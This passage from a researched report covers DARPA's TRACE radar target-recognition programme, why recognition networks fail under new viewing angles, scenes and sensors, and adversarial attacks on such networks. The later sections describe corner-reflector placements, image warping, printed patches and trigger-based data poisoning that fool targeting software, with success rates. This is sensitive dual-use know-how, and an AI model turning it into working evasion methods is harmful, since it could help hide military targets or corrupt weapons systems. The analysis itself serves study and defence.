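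The prototype is good evidence on the first goal, since speed and power are easy to measure on a bench. Defense Daily gives no detection probability or false-alarm rate, so the demonstration does not show whether the system met the other two goals. The company made its claims before the harder tests that DARPA planned next, which would use more difficult surroundings and target types to see how far performance would fall. DARPA planned to evaluate the system again after another nine months.

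### What the budget documents add

The sensor budget in DARPA's annual justification to Congress contains an entry called "Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) Technology". The entry does not mention TRACE, so the link is an inference, though the evidence for it is strong. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015) starts the entry in the 2015 fiscal year, which ran from October 2014 to September 2015 and included both the TRACE call and the contract. The planned work included decoy rejection and a low-cost radar processor built from commercial mobile computing parts. Later editions add learning from minimal data and a flight demonstration. Funding stopped after the 2019 fiscal year, which included January 2019, 42 months after July 2015.

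One of the entry's three core areas matches none of TRACE's published goals. In that area, DARPA wanted algorithms that adapt during use and direct the sensor according to how well recognition is going, presumably by steps such as collecting another image from a better angle. The entry's funding may therefore have covered more than TRACE.

The table combines the 2015, 2017, 2018 and 2019 exhibits. Where exhibits give different amounts for the same year, it shows the earliest and latest amounts.

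| Fiscal year | Earliest figure, $ million | Latest figure, $ million | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 11.0 | 11.0 | Planned: measure existing algorithms, collect radar data, start new algorithms |
| 2016 | 17.0 | 16.3 | Reported: first evaluation, better decoy rejection, start of processor design |
| 2017 | 24.8 | 23.8 | Planned: tests on targets with little or no training data, fewer false alarms |
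| 2018 | 18.7 | 10.6 | Planned: flightworthy processor, laboratory test with a tactical radar, first flight |
| 2019 | 8.4 | 3.1 | Planned: more flights, less training data |

The latest figures add up to about $65 million. If all of it went to TRACE, the contract with Deep Learning Analytics was less than a tenth of the total. Some of the rest may have gone to collecting radar data and flying test aircraft, which are expensive. DARPA may also have paid other companies to develop competing software, though Military & Aerospace Electronics names only Deep Learning Analytics.

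Only the 2016 row contains reported results, which come from DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017). DARPA evaluated a first set of results from the new algorithms and found that they matched or exceeded "comparable state-of-the-art algorithms". It did not name the other algorithms or the test images in the document, and gave no scores. Merely matching existing systems would also not have been good enough for pilots, since DARPA started TRACE because those systems had an unacceptable false-alarm rate.

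The test planned for 2017 would have been more informative. DARPA intended to evaluate the software on "denied targets", its term for targets with limited or no training data, and to measure how quickly the software learned. An opponent's new launcher would be such a target. The exhibits of 2018 and 2019 list plans for this entry but no accomplishments, so the outcome is not given there. According to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), work in the final year was to focus on "significantly reducing training data requirements", so DARPA evidently still considered the need for data too great four years after the start.

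### Did the system fly?

DARPA planned the first flight for the 2018 fiscal year. Its 2019 exhibit, issued six months after that year ended, lists "additional flight demonstrations" for 2019, which suggests but does not confirm that a first flight had taken place. DARPA may have carried the wording over from its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), which used the same phrase in February 2018, when the software's flight hardware was still to be developed.

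Across 2018 and 2019, the two years meant for flights, the entry received about $13 million less than DARPA had first planned, which gives some reason to doubt that a flight took place. The 2019 exhibit explains the changes only for the sensor budget as a whole, citing transfers to small-business research and other reallocations for 2018, and a cut by Congress for 2019. A smaller budget can still pay for a test flight, especially on an aircraft already flying a suitable radar. A flight in 2018 or 2019 seems more likely than not, but these documents do not establish it.

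DARPA's public summary of TRACE now marks the programme as complete and gives no results. It and the budget exhibits omit nearly everything a pilot would want to know:

- the detection probability and the number of false alarms per square kilometre
- the share of decoys that the software rejected
- its accuracy on the denied targets, and how many images it needed to learn a new one
- whether it worked as well in the air as in the laboratory

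Secrecy is an obvious reason for not publishing the results, since knowing the share of decoys rejected would help an opponent design better decoys. The results may also have been disappointing. The public evidence fits both explanations.

It is also unclear whether any aircraft adopted the software. DARPA had prepared for this by working with Open Mission Systems, a set of standard interfaces that lets the same software run on different aircraft. In March 2019 it still described the handover to the armed forces as something it planned to do. It also intended to extend the software to a cloud computing system at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the American government. An analyst there has more time than a pilot, and a data centre has little need for a 20-watt processor, so this use would have depended much less on the part of TRACE for which there is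 public evidence. Also in March 2019, General Dynamics Mission Systems, a large defence contractor, acquired Deep Learning Analytics.

### Later programmes

DARPA's 2019 exhibit lists a successor, Cross-Domain Multi-Modality Sensing & Targeting, with a request of $10.3 million for 2020. It would build on the ATR work but divide the task among several sensors, for instance on small satellites and small drones. One sensor would search a wide area and hand each target to another. It is hard to make sure that the second sensor is looking at the same vehicle, which may have moved in the meantime or be among similar ones.

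In June 2022 BAE Systems announced a $7.8 million contract from the Air Force Research Laboratory to work on a related idea. Under the Multi-Sensor Exploitation for Tactical Autonomy (META) programme, the company was to supply machine learning software that combines data from different sensors to detect and recognise targets.

Combining sensors could greatly reduce false alarms. In the earlier hypothetical area with 10 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, a system that finds 90% of launchers but also reports 5% of the other vehicles is right in about 15% of its reports. If the system adds a second sensor with the same error rates and reports a vehicle only when both sensors identify it as a launcher, it finds 81% of the launchers and wrongly reports 0.25% of the other vehicles, provided the sensors' errors are unrelated. That makes about eight correct reports and two or three false ones, so about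 77% of reports are right. In practice the errors will often be related. A lorry of the same size and shape as a launcher, or a decoy designed for both sensors, may mislead both.

TRACE left out moving vehicles, which are the subject of a separate DARPA programme, Moving Target Recognition. Motion smears and displaces a vehicle in a SAR image, and the software has to correct this before it can compare the vehicle with those it has learned.

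Companies have continued to move recognition software onto aircraft, including an F-35 fighter in a 2026 test. Airframer reports that the system Lockheed Martin flew off the American west coast in 2025 ran on small, low-power hardware, without a large ground station or cloud service. DARPA had wanted the same arrangement from TRACE, though Lockheed Martin may have developed it independently. The software could also give the radar new tasks automatically, much like the sensor control described in DARPA's budget entry. ASDNews' *LM Revolutionizes Maritime Surveillance with AI-Powered Technology* (2025) says the system has the potential for "unprecedented accuracy", but this is promotional language about a company's own test, and the targets were ships, not the land vehicles that TRACE was meant to find.

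## Why do systems that score well in tests fail in new conditions?

A recognition system learns from one set of images and then has to work on others, which may come from a different radar, height or country. Engineers call this difference distribution shift. A system that correctly identifies about 97% of vehicles in images like its training images can fall below 25% on images from new places, and its confidence scores may not fall with its accuracy.

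### What changes a vehicle's image

A radar image depends heavily on the depression angle, the angle below horizontal at which the radar beam points. On flat ground, the shadow of a 3-metre truck shrinks from about 11 metres at 15 degrees to less than 2 metres at 60, so a network trained on images taken at 15 degrees may rely on a shadow that is mostly gone at 60.

Another radar may use a different wavelength, resolution or polarisation (the direction in which the waves oscillate), and each affects which surfaces appear bright. The ground also changes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the echo from grass depends on its height, density and water content. The same field can therefore look different in spring and autumn. Snow changes the colours in a video image and may cover part of the vehicle.

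Trees and buildings also alter the vehicle's own image. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the same car at the same angle in several places. Next to trees, layover from the trees adds echoes to the car's, and near a factory, the shadows of other objects hide part of the car. Researchers often imitate partial cover by setting some pixels to zero, which does not look like a real obstruction.

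A vehicle's crew can open hatches, turn the turret, load fuel drums or spread a net, and a hit may blow the turret off. Any of these changes can remove a corner that reflected the radar pulse straight back, or create a new one.

### MSTAR, the standard test

MSTAR, the benchmark on which networks score about 99%, contains few of these changes. It is named after the American research programme that produced it, Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition. Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross report in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)* that a radar from Sandia National Laboratories collected the public images near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. The release has 17,096 image patches, of which 2,539 show a geometric test object and 14,557 show ten types of vehicle. According to Liu and colleagues, more than half of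 all studies of radar target recognition still rely on MSTAR.

In the standard test, a network trains on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and then classifies 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. That difference lengthens the shadow of a 3-metre-tall truck by less than 1.5 metres. According to the vehicle-by-vehicle counts in Wise and colleagues, both sets show the same 14 vehicles. Eight of the ten types have only one vehicle each, so a network can get a perfect score for the T-62 tank without being trained or tested on a second T-62.

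The release also contains images taken under extended operating conditions, which differ more from the training images. Some were taken at 30 and 45 degrees, some show tanks carrying fuel drums or extra armour, and a few show vehicles with open hatches or turned turrets. These conditions were central to the original programme. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) argued in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* that a system built on measured examples works only in situations those examples cover, and they preferred systems that predict a vehicle's appearance from a model.

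The usual extended test keeps the training angle at 17 degrees and uses three vehicle types: a howitzer, a wheeled scout car and an anti-aircraft gun. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of published methods, found an average accuracy of 98.15% at 30 degrees and 76.32% at 45 degrees. One method scored 36.32% at 45 degrees, barely better than guessing. The high average at 30 degrees is only partly reassuring, because distinguishing three very different vehicles is much easier than distinguishing ten.

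### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

In MSTAR, a network can often identify a vehicle's type from the grass around it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle*, took patches of 128 by 128 pixels and blacked out the central 96 by 96, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The same network design scored 99.1% on complete patches. The network scores are averages over three training runs.

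Researchers had warned of this since 2004, but the experiment does not prove that a network trained on complete patches uses the grass, because the network in the experiment had only grass to learn from. Shaya also cites a 2021 study by Belloni and colleagues, who altered the test images of a classifier trained on complete images. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when they removed the background and to 27% when they removed the vehicle. Part of both drops may have occurred because the classifier had not been trained on images with parts missing.

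Li and colleagues measured the background's share of the decision more carefully, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. They split each image into target (T), shadow (S) and background (B), and replaced regions with weak noise in every combination. If v is the network's raw score for the correct class when it receives only the regions in brackets, the background's contribution is

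1/3 × [v(B) − v(none)] + 1/6 × [v(B,T) − v(T)] + 1/6 × [v(B,S) − v(S)] + 1/3 × [v(B,T,S) − v(T,S)]

Each difference is what the background adds to the regions already present, and the weights average these differences over every order in which the three regions could be added. Across eight networks, the background supplied between 27% and 50% of the total contribution. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, also had the largest background share, and the vehicle supplied only 27% of its decision. Accuracy on MSTAR therefore does not show whether a network has learned to recognise vehicles.

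The grass helps the networks identify a vehicle because the ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the background's differs between vehicle types but is nearly the same in the training and test images of each type. When Li and colleagues varied this ratio at random, the background contributed less, but the larger networks still used the texture of the ground. Both patterns probably arose because each vehicle stood on its own piece of ground, though the details of the data collection that could confirm this are not public.

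### What a more varied data set shows

The National University of Defense Technology in China built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. A drone imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle at four depression angles, on two radar bands, in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone terrain and bare soil. The published total of 194,324 counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, so there are about 97,000 distinct images.

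Liu and colleagues tested ten networks on the dataset. In one test they split the images at random, and in the others they kept images taken under certain conditions out of the training set. Random guessing would give 2.5% accuracy.

| Difference between training and test images | Best accuracy among ten networks |
|---|---|
| Random split, all conditions in both sets | 96.4% |
| New radar band | 89.2% |
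| New polarisation | 84.6% |
| Depression angle of 30° after training at 15° | 63.2% |
| Depression angle of 45° after training at 15° | 45.1% |
| Depression angle of 60° after training at 15° | 21.3% |
| City, factory and woodland after training on open ground | 33.6% |
| Vehicle seen from directions outside the 60° sector used in training | 29.0% |

Accuracy falls far less with a new band or polarisation than with a new angle or scene. The harder tests had smaller training sets, with about 19,000 to 28,000 images instead of 68,000. But the test with a new band had only 27,711 training images and accuracy still reached 89%, so a shortage of images explains little of the large drop in accuracy on other tests. The task is also harder than a pilot's in one way, because many of the 40 types are similar cars and vans. A system that only had to separate launchers from lorries would probably lose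 less accuracy.

Shaya repeated the test with new scenes and measured how much of the loss came from the background. On complete images, accuracy fell from 96.8% in the training scenes to 22.8% in the new ones. A network given only the background fell from 75.6% to 6.9%, so what it had learned about the ground was of little use in new scenes. A network given only a square around the vehicle reached 30.8% in the new scenes, so including the rest of the background had lowered the first network's accuracy there.

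However, removing the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. The square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle about 45, so some ground remained. But trees and buildings also change the vehicle's own echoes. A network that used only the vehicle's pixels would still fail in most of these images.

Accuracy falls more regularly as the angle moves away from those used in training. With 230 training images per type in every case, Shaya found an average accuracy of 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% at that angle.

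Air forces will often have images of most vehicles from a given angle but none of a few important ones. To imitate this, Shaya trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees, and of ten other types only at 15 degrees. The network correctly identified 9.0% of the 60-degree images of those ten types, compared with 22.4% when it was trained without 60-degree images of any type. It mistook 89.5% of them for one of the other 30 types, whereas random guessing would do so 75% of the time. Apparently it had learned that any image that looked as if it was taken at 60 degrees must show one of the 30.

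The system identified those 30 types correctly 68.6% of the time, so a user could easily have thought it worked at this angle. An opponent's new launcher, which DARPA would have called a denied target, is like the ten missing types, so the system would tend to report it as some other vehicle.

### The missile detector that was right a quarter of the time

A US Air Force test shows how misleading a system's confidence can be. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then the assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a recent test of an experimental recognition program. The original report is Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's news digest of 13 December, *Ukraine defense* (2021), refers readers to it.

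The program performed well on data from one sensor, which searched at a slant for one surface-to-surface missile. It then had to use data from a different sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost straight above. According to Simpson, it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its own estimate of its accuracy was 90%. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and thought the Air Force should continue such work.

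The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so readers cannot tell from this account which change lowered accuracy. Defense One also does not give the number of images or say whether "accurate" refers to the share of missiles found or the share of reports that were correct. The 25% is a general's spoken estimate. Still, one would expect a drop of this size given the later radar tests, in which a network trained at 15 degrees scored about 21% at 60 degrees.

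The gap between 25% and 90% is a failure of calibration. Somebody who reads "90%" on a display expects one wrong answer in ten, but here three in four were wrong. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, engineers sort the system's N answers into groups by stated confidence, for instance all those between 80% and 90%. In each group they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were right:

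ECE = sum over all groups of (n_g / N) × |share right in g − average confidence in g|

where n_g is the number of answers in group g. Suppose a system gives 100 answers. It states a confidence of 90% for 60 of them, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 60% for the other 40, of which 24 (60%) are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06. If Simpson's 90% was the average confidence, the missile detector's error was at least 0.65, however the answers fell into groups.

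A system can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without being useful. One that gave every answer 25% confidence and was right a quarter of the time would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would not help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one. Wise and colleagues, who worked at or for the Air Force Research Laboratory, therefore averaged a similar calibration error with a measure of how well the scores separate targets from other objects.

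Overconfidence is easy to reduce if the conditions stay the same. A common method divides all the raw scores by a constant before turning them into shares. The earlier example had raw scores of 4 for launcher, 2 for tank and 1 for truck, which gave confidences of 84%, 11% and 4%. Halving the scores gives 63%, 23% and 14%. This doesn't change the order of the classes, so it doesn't change accuracy. But engineers need labelled images to choose the constant, and a constant that suits the first sensor may be wrong for the second. The Air Force would have needed labelled images from the second sensor to discover that the confidence scores were wrong, and with enough such images it could have retrained the program.

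### Project Maven's scores

Project Maven provides most of the public evidence on distribution shift in real operations. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to find objects in drone video with computer vision. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of intelligence and has been used by American forces to select targets. Nearly all the published accuracy figures come from the reporting of one journalist, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, who wrote about the system in 2024 and published the book *Project Maven* in 2026.

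*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter article summarising Bloomberg reporting, says that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It adds that the training data came largely from deserts and that Maven's success rate fell elsewhere. The article does not say how many images the test used or how it counted false alarms, so the figures do not show how often Maven's reports were right.

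In one of the book's examples, according to the review *The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026), models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In an interview with The Wire China, Manson put the Philippine figure at 30% or lower and said that the objects were different as well as the background. As in the Air Force's case, several things changed together.

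In Ukraine, the algorithms could not recognise objects in the snow, Manson told The Wire China. They also could not detect tanks whose turrets had been blown off, so they were no use for checking whether an attack had succeeded. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The Americans then collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and the companies retrained their algorithms. The scores rose again, "but that took time", and she does not give the later scores or say how long it took.

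Maven still produced ten wrong detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine, according to *The AI that transformed American warfare*. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 wrong detections. The radar systems in Dougherty's 2005 study produced about one per square kilometre while finding 90% of targets, but they used a different sensor in different places, so the comparison is weak evidence of which software is better.

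The most recent information concerns ships. In 2023 the Americans began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and they have since shown their most senior officer an algorithm that recognises a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be", despite an enormous amount of data. Some of the algorithms use video from boats with a single camera, so a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt the tracking.

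Manson also said the Maven team struggled for a long time to measure accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The individual percentages are therefore less reliable than the overall pattern, which agrees with the controlled radar experiments.

### Would enough data solve the problem?

There is a good case that these failures come from gaps in the training data. Accuracy on ATRNet-STAR is above 96% when the training images cover every scene and angle in the test, and in Ukraine new images brought the scores back up. Simpson also blamed failure on having the wrong data. On this view, the way to fix a failure in snow is to collect pictures of snow.

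The 96% is probably too high, though, because the images were split at random. Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical. A random split puts some of these near-copies in the training set and others in the test set, so the test partly measures memorisation of the training images.

Adding more images of the same kind also brings diminishing returns. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training images. If going from 1,000 images to 10,000 adds 15 points, the next 15 points take 90,000 more. The extra images may not help at all in conditions far from those in the training set. Liu and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt network, a modern convolutional design, on about 24,000 images from 15 degrees, and Shaya trained one on about 8,000. Accuracy was 63% with the larger set and 55% with the smaller at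 a test angle of 30 degrees, 45% and 41% at 45 degrees, and 21% and 22% at 60 degrees. The two studies used different training settings and test images, so small differences aren't meaningful, but there is no sign that three times the data helped at 60 degrees.

Varied training data works better if it includes something close to the new condition. For a test at 45 degrees, Shaya got 71.0% by training only on images at 30 degrees and 63.9% by splitting the same number of images between 15 and 30 degrees. The mixture might have done better with more images at each angle.

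Collecting images of every combination of conditions is impractical. ATRNet-STAR uses four depression angles, five scenes, two bands and four polarisation settings. With the vehicle viewed at five-degree intervals all the way round, these make 11,520 combinations for each vehicle type, but the data set has about 2,400 images per type. Including open or closed hatches and the presence or absence of a net would raise the number of combinations to 46,080, without counting changes of season. The project took nearly two years even though its organisers could hire the vehicles and park them where they liked, and most of its flights took place in dry weather.

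*Artificial Intelligence* (Jatho and Kroll, 2022), an essay in the US Naval Institute's journal, cites research showing that networks trained on one type of photo distortion can match or beat people on it but get no better at other types. Rain on the lens and electrical noise would each need their own training images, as would any distortion nobody has thought of. Images that an opponent has deliberately altered are a further problem.

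#### Simulated images

Images simulated from 3D models could fill some of the gaps. Researchers usually test the idea on SAMPLE, a public set that pairs measured radar images of ten vehicle types with simulated ones. It has 806 pairs for training and 539 for testing, and the vehicles face only a 70-degree range of directions.

Results on SAMPLE probably overstate how well a system would perform in operations, because the dataset's creators used detailed records of the real vehicles to make the simulated images match. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) and *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) both warn that such a close match is unlikely in operations, where the vehicles may differ significantly from the 3D models. An air force that models a launcher from a few photographs does not know what is on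 its far side or which hatches its crew leaves open. In a fair test, researchers would build the 3D models without access to the measured vehicles. The simulated images would still differ from measured ones in speckle and background, as Liu and colleagues found in existing simulated sets, so a network could again learn the wrong cues.

#### Large pretrained models

Another approach starts with a model already trained on many unlabelled images. Developers at the university that made ATRNet-STAR trained SARATR-X on about 180,000 radar images by hiding parts of the images for it to fill in, then trained it further on labelled vehicles. HiViT has the same network design but no radar pretraining, so comparing the two in the tests by Liu and colleagues shows roughly what the pretraining adds.

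| Test | HiViT | SARATR-X | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 86.8% | 96.4% | 9.6 |
| New radar band | 70.7% | 89.2% | 18.5 |
| New polarisation | 67.1% | 84.6% | 17.5 |
| New depression angles | 31.4% | 39.9% | 8.5 |
| New directions | 22.8% | 26.4% | 3.6 |
| New scenes | 15.8% | 19.5% | 3.7 |

The pretraining helps a lot when the radar changes but little when the scene changes. This may be because learning to fill in hidden parts of radar images mostly teaches a model what terrain looks like, which Shaya suggests but has not tested. Shaya found that with the vehicle blacked out, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR, about six points more than the ConvNeXt network, although the two scored the same on complete images.

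*Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes a model that combines images with language and is meant to become an assistant for radar analysts. Shaya tested two general models of this kind, CLIP and its radar version SARCLIP, with their weights fixed. In these early tests, both did much worse on MSTAR than networks trained for the task. Further training might close that gap, but a high score on MSTAR would not show how well the models work on new scenes.

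#### Retraining during operations

Of the remedies, retraining on images from the new place has the best record, but it comes last, after the system has begun to fail. It also depends on people who can label the images correctly. According to *The AI that transformed American warfare*, a single Maven algorithm might need 10,000 labelled images. The Wire China reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

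In 2003, the Air Force Research Laboratory published AdaptSAPS, a test of faster adaptation described by Wise and colleagues. A system starts with 72 images of one T-72 tank and 72 of background. It then goes through simulated missions of 120 images each, with other vehicles and harder backgrounds, and after every answer it is told whether a target was there. The first version assumed that this feedback was always correct. In a war, the feedback would come from analysts looking at the same poor images, and a system that learned from their mistakes could get worse.

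More data solves the problem for conditions that people have foreseen, can photograph and have time to label. A long campaign against familiar vehicles may meet these requirements after the first few weeks, but a pilot cannot count on that on the first night of a war.

Shaya proposes a check for unfamiliar viewing angles that doesn't require a better network. The radar's angle is always known, so software can compare it with the closest angle in the training images of each candidate class and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The check can't catch a missing turret or a net, because the data accompanying the image doesn't record them.

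## Can an opponent fool the recognition software with small, designed changes?

Snow or a turned turret can mislead a recognition system by accident, but an opponent who knows how the system works can also search for a change that will mislead it. An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, to make a trained model give a wrong answer. Researchers demonstrated such examples as early as 2014, according to DARPA's *SABER*, the summary of a programme that tests these attacks on military systems.

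For an image x of a vehicle whose correct class is y, the attacker looks for the altered image x′ that solves

maximise L(f(x′), y), subject to |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here f(x′) is the network's answer, L is the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) and ε is the largest change allowed in any pixel. The loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct class. If an altered image lowers a network's confidence in correctly recognising a launcher from 84% to 10%, the loss rises from 0.17 to 2.3. Wickramasinghe and colleagues shrank networks to fit small chips and also tested them against such attacks, with ε set to 8/255, so no pixel could change by more than about 3% of the range from black to white.

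The attack works like training in reverse. The program calculates how each pixel affects the loss, then shifts the pixels to increase it without changing the weights. It usually repeats this ten or twenty times.

### Why small changes work

Tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in a network's score. Suppose a network multiplied each of the 16,384 pixels in an MSTAR image by 0.01 or −0.01 and added the results to get its score for "launcher". If an attacker changed every pixel by 8/255 in the harmful direction, the score would fall by about 5. In the earlier example, the launcher scored 4 and the tank 2, so this fall would be enough to change the answer. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only 0.04, because most of the changes would cancel out. Real networks are more complicated, but they behave roughly like this for small changes.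 A network that is reliable on images with speckle can therefore still fail on noise designed by an attacker.

Networks also rely on features that have little to do with the vehicle, such as the ground around it. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *SRAW-Attack* that an attacker can exploit this, because changes to the background are harder to notice than changes to the vehicle.

Two networks trained on similar images tend to learn similar features, so an image that fools one often fools the other. Engineers call this transfer. An attacker who has never seen the real network can therefore train a substitute and design an attack against it that may also work on the original.

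### What the attacker knows and can change

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the complete network, including its weights, while in a black-box attack the attacker has to use a substitute network or learn from the original's outputs. Most of the high success rates in research papers come from white-box attacks. An attacker also may or may not know which radar the opponent uses and the direction from which it will observe the target.

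Whether the attacker can edit the image itself matters just as much. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office responsible for this research, described both cases in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). An attacker with access to the sensor data can add noise to it, while one who knows the algorithm can sometimes design a sticker for a real object that makes the software overlook the object or mistake a tank for a school bus.

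Editing the data is easier than a physical attack in a laboratory but probably less useful in a war, because an opponent who has broken into an aircraft's computer could delete a launcher from the list of reports instead. A physical attack is the only practical option for a crew hiding a launcher in a wood.

### Why radar is a special case

An opponent can alter a radar image only by changing what reflects the pulse, so they cannot brighten one chosen pixel. A piece of metal adds a bright point whose shape depends on how the radar turns echoes into an image, and it cannot add one in a shadow, where no pulse arrives. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, criticise an earlier attack for relying on bright points in shadows.

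The effect also has to work from different viewing angles. Researchers usually use corner reflectors, each made of three metal plates at right angles that send the pulse straight back, as the corner of the M35's cargo bed does. Each reflector gives a strong return over only about a quarter of the circle around it. Unlike a printed sign, which looks much the same from a few degrees to the side, a reflector changes in brightness as the aircraft moves round it.

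People find radar images hard to read, so an attacker may be able to add a few bright points without arousing suspicion. But Lemeire and colleagues report that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a synthetic aperture radar. All the published evaluations are simulations, including those described as physical attacks.

### Simulated reflectors

Earlier simulations assumed that the attacker knew exactly where the radar would be, but Lemeire and colleagues did not. For each of the ten MSTAR vehicle types, their program looked for one arrangement of reflectors that would mislead a network from as many directions as possible. It calculated the reflectors' echoes, turned them into an image and added that image to the real radar images of the vehicle. They tested the attack on AConvNet, a network designed for radar, which classified 99.6% of test images correctly before the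 attack.

The fooling rate is the share of images that the network classifies correctly without the reflectors but incorrectly with them, averaged over the ten types.

| Reflectors | What the attacker knows about the viewing direction | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four, placed at random | Nothing | 7.4% |
| Three, designed | Nothing | 40.7% |
| Four, designed | Nothing | 69.1% |
| Eight, designed | Nothing | 82.2% |
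| One, designed | Correct to within 45° | 47.3% |
| One, designed | Exact | up to 99.2% |

The comparison between random and designed placement is the most useful result. Both arrangements had four reflectors that together covered every direction, so the difference of about 62 points comes from the design, not just from adding bright metal.

The 99.2% is much less meaningful, because the test used the same image the program had designed the attack for. Earlier papers also assumed the image would be the same, so their high scores are little evidence of how well an attack would work against an aircraft, which may approach from any direction. A satellite's viewing direction is easier to predict, because its orbit is known and the vehicle's crew decides which way to park.

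In the main test, the attacker had the complete network. Lemeire and colleagues also tried the reflectors on networks they weren't designed for. Reflectors designed for AConvNet fooled AlexNet, an older general-purpose network, 76.9% of the time, a higher rate than on AConvNet itself. Reflectors designed for the other networks were less effective when tried on a different one, and MobileNetV2 was fooled least often in every case. The attacks probably transferred more easily than they would in a war, because all five networks were trained on the same collection of images. An opponent would have to train a substitute network on other images, perhaps from a different radar.

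Several simplifications probably favour the attacker. The simulation ignores echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the hull. It assumes that the vehicle never blocks the radar's view of a reflector, that the reflectors are placed exactly, and that the attacker knows the radar well. MSTAR images have no absolute brightness scale, so Lemeire and colleagues had to choose how bright a reflector should appear next to a tank. They warn that some of the computed positions could obstruct moving parts or sensors on a real vehicle, and that the crew would have to readjust the reflectors after driving off.

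A high fooling rate also does not mean that the vehicle is hidden. The attack counts as a success if the network gives any wrong label, and nearly all the labels in MSTAR are military vehicles. If the network labels a T-72 tank as a T-62, the pilot may attack anyway. The experiment did not test detection, and extra bright points would probably make the vehicle easier for a CFAR detector to find.

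### Warped images

Zhang and colleagues attacked the image directly by bending it slightly, as if it were printed on rubber, whereas most digital attacks add noise. Their method bends the background more than the area around the vehicle. They tested it on eight networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, all trained on MSTAR. Each network classified between 96% and 99.7% of the unaltered test images correctly.

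When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, the attack changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 78.6% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 70.6% for ConvNeXt to 85.9% for a transformer called Swin-T. Eight older attacks averaged between 69.6% and 74.1% on the same networks, so the new method is only moderately stronger. The altered images were meant to look unsuspicious, and by two of three measures they resembled the originals more than the images from any other attack did. Even so, they scored only 0.57 for structural similarity to the originals, where identical images score 1.

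This experiment is better evidence about the networks than about what an opponent could do. No arrangement of metal on the ground is known to bend a radar image in this way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that carrying out the attack physically "remains challenging" and suggest that deceptive jamming, which sends false echoes to the radar, might be a way to do it.

### Printed patterns and aerial cameras

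Printed patterns are better suited to attacking video, because a camera records them roughly as printed. DARPA's earlier programme on these attacks released APRICOT, a data set for measuring how well physical patches work against object detectors in the real world. However, DARPA cautions in its summary of SABER that even physical tests of such attacks typically took place under much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield.

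Distance seriously limits patterns meant to fool aircraft. In the earlier example of a camera with 640 pixels across two degrees, one pixel covers about 55 centimetres at a range of 10 kilometres. A panel 2 metres square fills only 13 or 14 pixels, and detail smaller than a pixel blurs into an average colour. At 2 kilometres the same panel fills more than 300 pixels, so the pattern can be far more detailed. In principle, a pattern could therefore fool a small, low-flying drone more easily than a pilot's long-range camera. Haze, shadows and mud would weaken the pattern at either distance. An infrared camera would not detect printed colours unless the inks also changed how the surface gives off heat.

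### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also secretly place misleading images in the database used to train the network, as Biometric Update's *Intel takes the lead on DARPA effort to end machine-learning spoofing* reported in 2020. If enough images of launchers are labeled "truck", the network learns to identify launchers as trucks. A subtler attack mislabels only images that contain a particular mark. The network then does well in ordinary tests but fails when a vehicle carries the mark.

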